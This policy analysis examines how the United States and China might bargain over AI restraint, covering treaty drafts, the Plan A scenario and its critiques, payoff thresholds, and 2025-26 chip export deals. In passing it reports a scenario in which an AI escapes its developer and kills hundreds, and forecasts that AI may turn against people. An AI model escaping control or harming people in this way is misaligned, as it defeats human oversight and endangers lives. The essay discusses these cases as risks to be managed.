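Other countries would receive more conventional compensation for joining, namely security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that stayed out would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions.

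The treaty is more specific about disputes than most proposals are. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could then demand more monitoring, require a country to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. It could also order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

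But such an inspection needs the consensus of the council, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. The Baruch Plan proposed abolishing the veto over punishment to avoid this problem, but the Soviet Union refused. Scher and colleagues keep the veto but let each country act alone. A party with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the other's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, as a last resort. The council would review the attack. Other parties would promise not to retaliate if it met the treaty's conditions, though a nuclear power might not keep that promise after its data centres were bombed.

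A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to destroy its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, or place them under the council's control. The chips would act as a deposit that a state loses by leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in past treaties. The requirement would probably work against a small country. But the United States and China would each be unlikely to surrender their chips when they had decided to resume the race, so for them the requirement depends on the same threat of force. Scher and colleagues suggest, as an option, that the two countries install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips.

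### Payment under the threat of war

Neither rival pays the other in the treaty. Scher and Thiergart's report on verification ends with short stories about possible futures, and in one of them the leader both restrains itself and pays.

The story begins in early 2026, when an American company working with its government builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to build a far more capable one, and threatens war if the work continues. To avoid a war that could become nuclear, the United States agrees to develop AI slowly and let China check that it does. China might also receive the previous generation of models or some of the money from American economic growth.

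China gives up little here except its threat to attack. It has few chips, so most of the monitoring takes place in the United States. The American government accepts a relative loss because it expects war to be worse. China has won better terms by making the lack of a deal more dangerous for both countries.

Older models would do little to reassure a government that feared the newest one enough to risk war. The inspections address that fear more directly, and the models and money would be an added incentive. If China thought the United States could hide its work, it would have little reason to accept money instead of the right to inspect, whatever the amount.

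In another of the stories, an AI system escapes from its developer and attacks critical infrastructure, killing hundreds of people. Both governments conclude that the race is too dangerous and limit the size of new training runs. Neither compensates the other, because both want the restraint, whereas in the earlier story a rival has to extract it. Scher and Thiergart offer the two stories as plausible examples, not forecasts.

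### The exchange in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a much more detailed bargain, Plan A. In this scenario from July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the deal would start with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, finding nearly all existing ones, and putting them in data centres that both sides can audit. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train the models, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at roughly the level of the most capable human experts and use those systems to work out how to make more advanced AI safe.

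Developers would also have to publish their research, which would make cheating easier to notice and let Chinese companies catch up. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo, the project's leader, wants other companies and countries to reach the frontier because he thinks it's dangerous for a few companies or one government to control the most capable systems.

China would receive American research and time to catch up in exchange for accepting inspections and giving up secret attempts to overtake the United States. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would agree because it shares American fears about AI and is losing the race, which makes an enforced tie attractive. Other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules.

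Plan A includes no payment to compensate the United States for its loss of position. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a generally sympathetic critique, the scenario starts with the United States holding 80 per cent of compute before the deal, China 8 per cent and everyone else 12 per cent. By 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 per cent, so the American advantage over China falls from tenfold to less than twofold.

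The rest of the world gains even more than China does. Spreading compute this widely might make the American loss easier to accept, by Snidal's argument about the number of competitors. But the United States would have to agree to the deal while China was still its only close rival.

Uneven economic growth could open new gaps between countries during the agreement. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, advanced AI makes the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A would confine this growth to special zones that all parties can monitor. It would also cap compute to limit each country to one doubling a year, but countries could trade their allowances. A country that wanted to grow faster would have to buy allowances from another, so the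 market could become a regular channel for side payments.

### What happens when Plan A fails

An agreement that lets compute accumulate for ten years makes a later race more dangerous. Forethought calculates that total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build more capable successors, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's model of Plan A has a milder form of the same problem, because the response window shrinks as compute grows.

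The plan would make the new compute easy to destroy. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, within America's. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If either side broke the agreement, the other could stop the messages and destroy the data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

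Under Plan A, both countries would keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in the proportions they had before the deal. If the deal collapsed and the rest of the chips were destroyed, the United States would again have ten times as much compute as China. This is the closest thing in the plan to compensation for the American loss. The United States would not regain its lead in algorithms, because Chinese companies would have learned the algorithms from the published research.

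The same arithmetic makes China's threat to destroy the data centres less believable than the United States' threat, although China's is the one that has to restrain the leading country. The United States could restore its 10 to 1 advantage by destroying them if China cheated, whereas destroying them in response to US cheating would leave China much further behind in compute than before. Forethought adds that the cheating country could copy its new models and methods to safety before it lost its data centres, so destruction might not cancel what it had gained.

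In nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because it fears retaliation. In Plan A, the same fear could also stop the victim of cheating from carrying out the punishment. The punishment would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheating country could soon rebuild, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls, and the pressure not to destroy most of the economy would be far greater.

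Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This might make the threat more believable, but the two countries would be trusting AI with that decision during a pause meant to find out whether they can trust it. Forethought also suggests that the countries stop adding chips and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. If the deal failed, there would be less compute to destroy and the race would be slower, though better software is easier for a secret project to steal.

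Punishment would also have to be quick. An intelligence explosion could take less than a day, so a government that spent two days deciding whether to destroy its own most valuable industry could be too late. Enforcement would be even harder with more participants. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of China but not the United States, which would then have to rely on China to punish a European violation.

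### The dispute over whether Plan A is a deal

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A specifies how the countries could punish each other but not how they would settle a disagreement. In a 2031 episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators consider this safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by phone until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

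The critique argues that international agreements should narrow what the parties have to bargain over. The World Trade Organization, for example, gives weaker countries a procedure meant to keep results from depending on strength alone. Without such a procedure, governments would be reluctant to make their economies vulnerable to a rival. A missing procedure may also be hard to add, since one that the United States could accept would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues supports this point, because it includes a procedure but its consensus rule can still leave the two countries deadlocked.

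The critique also argues that China probably would not see itself as losing. It puts the American lead in models at about eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. A rising country might not believe a gap of a few months could be fatal or see any reason to accept such an intrusive agreement.

One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better way to settle disputes. The author argued that even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation. If China did catch up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more.

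The first part of this reply is weaker than the second. An arrangement could be better for the world than an unrestricted race and still be unacceptable to both governments. The critic answered that the threat could also be used for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres if its economy depended less on chips. Nuclear powers can detect a missile launch by radar, but a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about it.

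The second part fits the bargaining models, in which the weaker side has more to gain from stopping. But it also means that the two countries may be most enthusiastic about a deal at different times. Friedman, who doubts that any one deal could satisfy both, points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage over the chip supply and would bargain for their own exemptions and guarantees. Canada and Mongolia would presumably want something in return for hosting data centres that a great power might bomb. Side payments could therefore be needed for many countries besides the two rivals.

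The AI Futures Project doesn't expect its Plan A to happen. Friedman reports that individual authors give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance, while Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. According to Friedman, the project also estimates a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A scenario can be used to test whether the parts of a plan fit together, though not to show that states would sign it. Criticism of Plan A has exposed several parts that may not fit together.

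Kokotajlo expects something less formal than a single treaty. He compares it to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, when officials were in constant contact and traded supplies for military action while still spying on each other. Frequent small exchanges would suit rivals who don't trust each other's long-term promises. The wartime allies also had a common enemy, and Plan A depends on both governments seeing uncontrolled AI as one.

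### When restraint needs little compensation

If both governments feared a race enough, the leader would stop without being paid. Aarne and Petrie's model can be used to estimate how high the risk would have to be. If cooperation is worth 1, winning the race 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe 0, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning prefers cooperation once the risk of catastrophe exceeds 16.7 per cent. At that risk, the expected value of racing is 1.5 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.167), or about 1, the same as cooperating.

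A leader that also cares about the gap between the two countries needs a stronger reason to stop. At k = 1, Grieco's formula makes winning worth 3 and losing worth −1.5, so the same race is worth 2.1 if no catastrophe occurs. The leader then does better by stopping only if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 52 per cent. The table gives the results for other values of k, assuming that cooperation leaves the two countries equal.

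| Leader's chance of winning | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any risk | Any risk | Any risk |
| 60% | Any risk | Above 17% | Above 52% |
| 80% | Above 17% | Above 52% | Above 79% |

How much the countries care about the gap between them makes no difference when they are evenly matched, since neither expects to come out ahead. It matters most when one has a large lead. If the American lead shrank, mutual restraint would therefore require less compensation, but the United States would also have less to offer.

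The thresholds also depend on how bad a catastrophe would be, and Scher and colleagues are worried about extinction. If a catastrophe counts as −10, a 10 per cent risk is enough to stop a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning from racing when k is 0 or 1, but not when k is 4. The claim that a 10 per cent risk should settle the matter is therefore reasonable for a government that puts survival far above rivalry, but it won't persuade one preoccupied with its rival.

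Kokotajlo thinks advanced AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. A president who agreed would need little or no compensation from China in most of these cases, but one who put the risk at 2 per cent would want a lot and might see Plan A as a gift to a competitor.

Payments can't solve the problem if both countries expect to win. Suppose each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent. With a k of 0, each expects 1.08 from racing, or 2.16 between them, while cooperation gives them only 2 to divide, so no transfer can satisfy both. If both put the risk at 20 per cent instead, each would expect 0.96 from racing and would agree to stop without any payment.

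## What the US–China bargains of 2025 and 2026 show

No state is known to have shared a frontier model's weights with a rival in return for compensation. The closest case is the bargaining between the United States and China over the chips used to train and run such models. In 2025 and 2026, the American government let companies sell China chips it had blocked, and charged the companies for permission. At the same time, it was negotiating with Beijing over tariffs, farm goods and rare earths, which are metals used in motors, missiles and electronics. China refines most of the world's rare earths.

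### Who paid for the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened AI chip, to sell in China under American export controls. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for it, which stopped sales. The government started issuing licences in July. In August, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips. President Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down.

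In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much more capable chip, for a 25 per cent share. He said he had told the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who had responded positively, but he announced no Chinese promise in return.

Collecting the money was awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. According to VectorShift, Nvidia said on its August 2025 earnings call that officials expected the 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it. For the H200, the government got around the problem by using an import tariff. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. The government can charge a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the country, which works like an export fee.

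In both arrangements, American companies were to pay their own government. Suppose a Chinese company buys an H200 for $30,000. The Treasury takes $7,500 and Nvidia keeps $22,500, but the United States as a whole receives $30,000, as it would without the fee. The Chinese company pays the same price and gets the same chip. In Grieco's formula, neither country's payoff changes, so the fee does not reduce the relative loss.

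China would bear the fee only if Nvidia raised its price. To keep $30,000 after giving up a quarter of its revenue, Nvidia would have to charge $40,000. The extra $10,000 would then be a real side payment, though it would come from Chinese companies, not the Chinese state.

The fee is closer to what Mayer called an internal side payment, except that here the companies paid the government to drop its objection. But the money went to the Treasury, and the officials and legislators who worried most about Chinese AI got nothing that addressed their concern.

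### What the January 2026 rule allowed

The Commerce Department set the terms for the H200 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed that they would deny a licence for such chips. They would now consider each application for the H200, or for chips of similar or lower performance, if the exporter met several conditions:

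- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The exports could not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers' chips.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment.
- The Chinese customer had to screen its own users, including those who would use the chips remotely.

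CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s, 85 per cent of them in the United States, so the cap would let China buy 850,000. AMD's equivalent chip brings the total to about 890,000, more than twice the 390,000 H200-equivalents that CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce in 2026. If the US government licensed every type of chip covered by the rule, the total could reach 2.3 million.

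An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so these numbers are comparable with Epoch AI's estimates. China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Another 890,000 would increase its total by about 45 per cent and reduce the American advantage from 7.2 times China's compute to 5 times.

Even if the US government spent its entire share on chips, it could not offset China's gain. A 25 per cent fee pays for one chip for every four exported, whatever the price, or about 220,000 in this case. The United States would need 890,000 more chips to keep the same absolute lead over China, and 6.4 million more to keep the same ratio.

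### The dispute over the sales

The bureau said the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's and protect the chip supply for American users. Trump also kept Nvidia's newest chips out of the deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a commercial argument, saying in July 2025 that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough chips to get them addicted to American technology. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy, as Fortune (2025) reported.

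CNAS considers the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Once a chip is in China, its buyer can pass it on or let someone else use it over the internet. In late 2024, researchers found that Huawei had probably used Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The rule relies on companies such as Alibaba to report suspicious customers, although Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services.

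The promise to protect American supply is also hard to believe. TSMC's chief executive said its capacity for advanced chips was "about three times short" of demand, and the main makers of the memory used in AI chips had sold out their production for 2026. These shortages also weaken the economic case for the sales. If Nvidia could sell everything it makes to American customers, a sale to China would bring the United States little extra money to offset the relative loss.

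CNAS concedes that the American lead will still widen under the rule if American compute keeps growing about threefold a year and exports to China stay capped at a fixed level. But the government can change the cap at any time, and chipmakers have good reason to ask for a higher one.

As a bargain between two states, the H200 policy was a one-sided American concession with conditions attached. The rule's obligations fall on exporters and their customers, and the Chinese government promised nothing under it. The United States therefore gained no right to inspect Chinese data centres and no limit on what China could build with the chips.

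### Why China bought so few chips

China largely turned the offer down. According to CNAS, Chinese customs officials reportedly told import agents that H200s could not enter the country, and other officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". The government was also discussing exemptions for universities and research. It published no formal ban, so it could still change its mind before the next summit.

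The H20 had fared no better. Fortune reported in August 2025 that a few Chinese customers had licences but that Nvidia had recorded no H20 revenue from China in the latest quarter. Kress thought sales could reach $2–5 billion in the following quarter if political problems eased. The government's 15 per cent share would then have been $300–750 million. Nvidia later put that quarter's H20 sales at about $50 million, of which 15 per cent would be about $7.5 million.

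Nvidia's forecasts suggest that legal sales of the H200 to China stayed well below the cap. In February and May 2026, Nvidia assumed that it would earn nothing from data-centre computing chips in China in the following quarter. By May, the US government had approved licences, but Nvidia did not know whether China would allow the imports, according to a summary on moomoo of that month's earnings call. The November forecast still included no such revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Forecasts are not sales figures, and some H200s may have entered China legally, but Nvidia is unlikely to have left out sales anywhere near the cap for four quarters in a row.

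The usefulness of the chips doesn't easily explain China's refusal, since Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage their main bottleneck. But buying American chips would take orders away from Huawei and leave China more exposed if the United States stopped selling again. If the chips were worth 10 units to Chinese AI developers, but did 6 units of harm to China's chip industry and another 5 by increasing China's dependence, China would refuse them even as a gift. Lutnick's remark about addiction probably strengthened the concern about dependence.

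The United States also did not need the revenue. Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in the second quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, more than twice as much as a year earlier. The Next Web (2026) concluded that Nvidia can lose a market the size of China and still grow. Money therefore had little influence on either government, which is a problem for proposals to settle an AI-sharing deal with cash.

### Rare earths and the truce of October 2025

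Concessions on other issues played a larger part. In April 2025, the month the United States blocked the H20, China restricted exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them, which American car and weapons makers depend on. When Washington reversed its decision on the H20 in July, Lutnick said the reversal was part of the deal on magnets. If so, this was the kind of issue linkage that could compensate a state for sharing AI.

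The exchange did not last. On 29 September the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business in which they held at least a 50 per cent stake. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October.

| What the United States agreed to do | What China agreed to do |
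|---|---|
| Suspend the ownership rule for a year | Suspend the October rare-earth controls for a year |
| Halve a 20 per cent tariff imposed over fentanyl | Act against exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl |
| Suspend new port fees on Chinese ships | Suspend its own new port fees on American ships |
| Keep other tariff increases on hold | Buy at least 12 million tons of soybeans by the end of 2025 and 25 million a year until 2028 |

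The US suspension of its ownership rule and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls are the clearest case of one concession depending on another. Both were to run for one year from 10 November 2025, and either government could restore its measure if the other did. Each side therefore kept something to withhold, as Russia and Ukraine did while exchanging fuel for warheads.

But neither side gave up much that it had held for long. China suspended three-week-old controls in return for the US suspending a month-old rule. The soybean purchases were a more ordinary payment, although China had been a major buyer before the trade war. A truce like this can stop both countries from losing more, but it doesn't compensate either for a lasting loss. It also rewards governments for inventing new restrictions that they can later trade away.

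The truce shows that China had leverage that money would not have given it. Rare earths cost little compared with AI chips, but a factory that runs out of rare-earth magnets has to stop. In the terms of the bargaining models, China could impose a large loss on the United States while taking a modest loss itself, and then offer to end the harm.

### What the three summits settled

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing summit, the two governments set up a Board of Trade to handle selected trade issues. They also pledged to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods.

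The Washington summit produced the clearest commitments on AI. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Neither AI commitment limits the models a country can build, lets either side inspect the other, or requires the United States to share anything.

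The trade terms were more specific. China agreed to import at least 10 million tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the leaders extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. The two sides would keep working on the tariff cuts, mainly for goods such as farm products and holiday decorations. The United States also wanted rare-earth shipments to return to an appropriate level, which suggests the earlier deals had not fully restored them.

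These terms did not make the AI channel depend on coal, tariffs or rare earths. No such link was needed, because each country gives up little by setting up a channel for reporting incidents, and the channel makes both safer. It did not weaken the United States relative to China, so there was no loss to compensate, just as there was none when the United States explained permissive action links to the Soviet Union. Announcing AI and trade terms together may have helped both leaders present the summit as a success, but that connects the terms much more loosely than a package deal would.

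At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), said that progress on farm trade was relatively easy compared with AI and chip controls, and that starting with something easy could build trust. The two governments seem to have followed this approach throughout the year. It makes agreement more likely, but the trade talks therefore provide little evidence about what China would offer in return for a concession on AI.

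The US may have linked chip export restrictions to its relations with China without putting the link in any agreement. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented computing power to Chinese companies, was suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments responded that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

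If Trump was right, the United States was enforcing its chip controls less strictly in exchange for good relations. This concession is easy to make because nobody has to announce it or defend it in Congress. But it is a poor basis for a lasting bargain, because China can't be sure it is getting the concession and the United States can end it without breaking a promise.

### The curbs of 16 November 2026

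Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department released a rule against renting American chips to Chinese companies abroad. Earlier controls covered physical shipments to China, but a Chinese company could still train its models on chips in a data centre in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes four main changes:

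- **Rented compute.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Services such as online shopping recommendations are exempt.
- **Risky destinations.** Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the chips are for an American company and the party sending them meets reporting requirements.
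- **Chip design.** Companies in China and some other countries will find it harder to show that the chips they order from foreign factories fall outside the controls.
- **Old rules.** The bureau formally cancelled a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration, which it had never enforced.

The threshold for a significant amount of compute is low. It is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in American export controls, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H200s at one data centre or a group of linked ones. But under the January rule, Chinese companies could apply to buy hundreds of thousands of H200s and keep them.

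This seems the wrong way round for a government worried about its lead, because it can cut off rented chips but can't take back chips it has sold. Part of the reason for the difference is that foreign data centres can offer newer chips, which the United States does not sell to China at all. Officials will consider applications under both rules case by case, so the practical difference will depend on how many they approve.

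The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chinese companies that rent compute abroad have therefore learned how quickly the United States can threaten their access. A recipient offered hosted use of an American model would remember this and give less in return.

The rule also removed an export-control category for AI model weights. The United States now has detailed procedures for licensing chips, including conditions and a fee, but a president who wanted to let a company sell its weights to China under set conditions would probably need new rules first.

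The curbs came partly out of a dispute within the American government. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. Congress was also pressing for stricter controls. The House had passed a bill on remote access, and some senators wanted Congress to review licences for advanced chip sales to China. A president who needed Congress's approval for such sales would have less freedom to use chips in a bargain with Beijing.

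China protested at once. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry promised to take "necessary steps" to protect China's interests. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026) notes that a deadline for a minerals deal was also approaching.

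Xi went ahead with the summit. He met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the two talked for an hour on the day the rule took effect. Soviet leaders likewise went ahead with the Moscow summit of 1972 although Nixon had just mined North Vietnam's harbours. Washington and Beijing wanted the truce enough to tolerate a serious dispute over chips. That is evidence against a tight link between the truce and the chip dispute, although China could still respond when the truce comes up for renewal in January.

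### What China thought Washington was trading

Washington treated a chip licence as a concession for which it could expect something in return, but Chinese officials considered the export controls wrong in the first place. In June 2026, when the United States moved to close other loopholes in its chip rules, China's commerce ministry said that Washington had repeatedly abused export controls and should correct its "erroneous practices" (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)). On this view, lifting a control only restores normal trade, so China does not owe the United States anything in return.

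The two governments measured concessions from different starting points. If a licence is worth 10 units to China, an American negotiator who starts from a ban thinks the United States is giving China 10, while a Chinese negotiator who starts from open trade thinks China is getting back 10 it had already lost. This disagreement would not matter in the bargaining models, because China will lack the chips without a deal whoever is to blame. But a government that has told its public the controls are illegitimate would find it humiliating to make concessions to have them removed. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem when the US Congress openly tied trade to emigration.

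The two governments disagreed about what the summits had settled. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the remote-access controls "a logical extension" of existing ones, while the Chinese foreign ministry said they went against the two sides' common understandings. The terms reported from the Washington summit included no freeze on chip controls. Either the leaders had reached a private understanding, in which case outsiders could not check who had broken it, or each side had left the summit with a different idea of the bargain. An agreement to share AI would need to list the new controls that each government could still introduce.

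### Taiwan's weapons as a bargaining chip

After the Beijing summit, Trump said he was holding back a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and that his decision "depends on China". The package included missiles, air defences and anti-drone equipment. Trump called it "a very good negotiating chip". He did not say what he wanted in return, but he had been pressing China to buy American aircraft, ethanol, soybeans, beef and sorghum.

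The political scientist Drezner (2026), in *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage*, treats this bargaining as an example of tactical linkage, in which a government ties unrelated issues together to gain leverage. He thinks tactical linkage can make sense for a country that has leverage over another on many issues, but he objects to using it without limit. He notes that the Nixon administration also used it. Most American governments since 1945 have preferred to negotiate each issue separately, because each has its own institutions and norms. Drezner considers this the right approach as long as those institutions seem to work.

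His objection applies to the AI dialogue agreed in Washington. A channel for reporting AI accidents is useful only if both governments keep it open during a quarrel. If either used it as leverage in a dispute over soybeans or tariffs, the channel might close when it was most needed. Keeping it separate from trade disputes would make it more reliable but give up a little bargaining power.

The arms sale also shows how two countries can both gain from a trade that harms a third. Suppose that cancelling the sale would leave the United States 1 unit worse off, China 5 units better off, and Taiwan 6 units worse off. If China paid the United States 3 units, both would end up 2 units better off, but the three together would be 2 units worse off. Taiwan is not part of the negotiation, though it could respond in ways that hurt the United States. Other American partners might also start to doubt US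 promises if Washington seemed willing to trade them away.

Trump's demands were a poor match for the concession as well. Farm exports would make the United States richer but do little to offset a stronger Chinese military position around Taiwan. The same would be true if he exchanged AI chips for soybeans, although American farmers would have good reason to support the deal.

### What the Gulf states paid

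The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia gave much more for American chips than China did. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity. The Emirates promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. They also agreed to align their security rules with American ones to keep the technology from reaching other countries.

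In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are far more advanced than the H200. The companies had to accept strict security and reporting requirements.

In these deals, the country receiving the chips also pays for data centres in the United States. If the Emirates installs 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi and finances another 100,000 in the United States, the difference between the two countries' compute stays the same. This is close to a gap-neutral payment. Because the payment is in compute, nobody has to work out how much money would restore the lead. But the promises would take years to carry out, and the American data centres might partly replace ones that other investors would have built anyway.

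China could not easily offer the same terms. Congress would be unlikely to let Chinese companies own large data centres in the United States, and Beijing would not adopt American security rules. The Gulf states depend on the United States for military protection and have no prospect of overtaking it in AI, so Washington had little reason to fear their gains. It mainly worried that Chinese companies might use their chips. G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.
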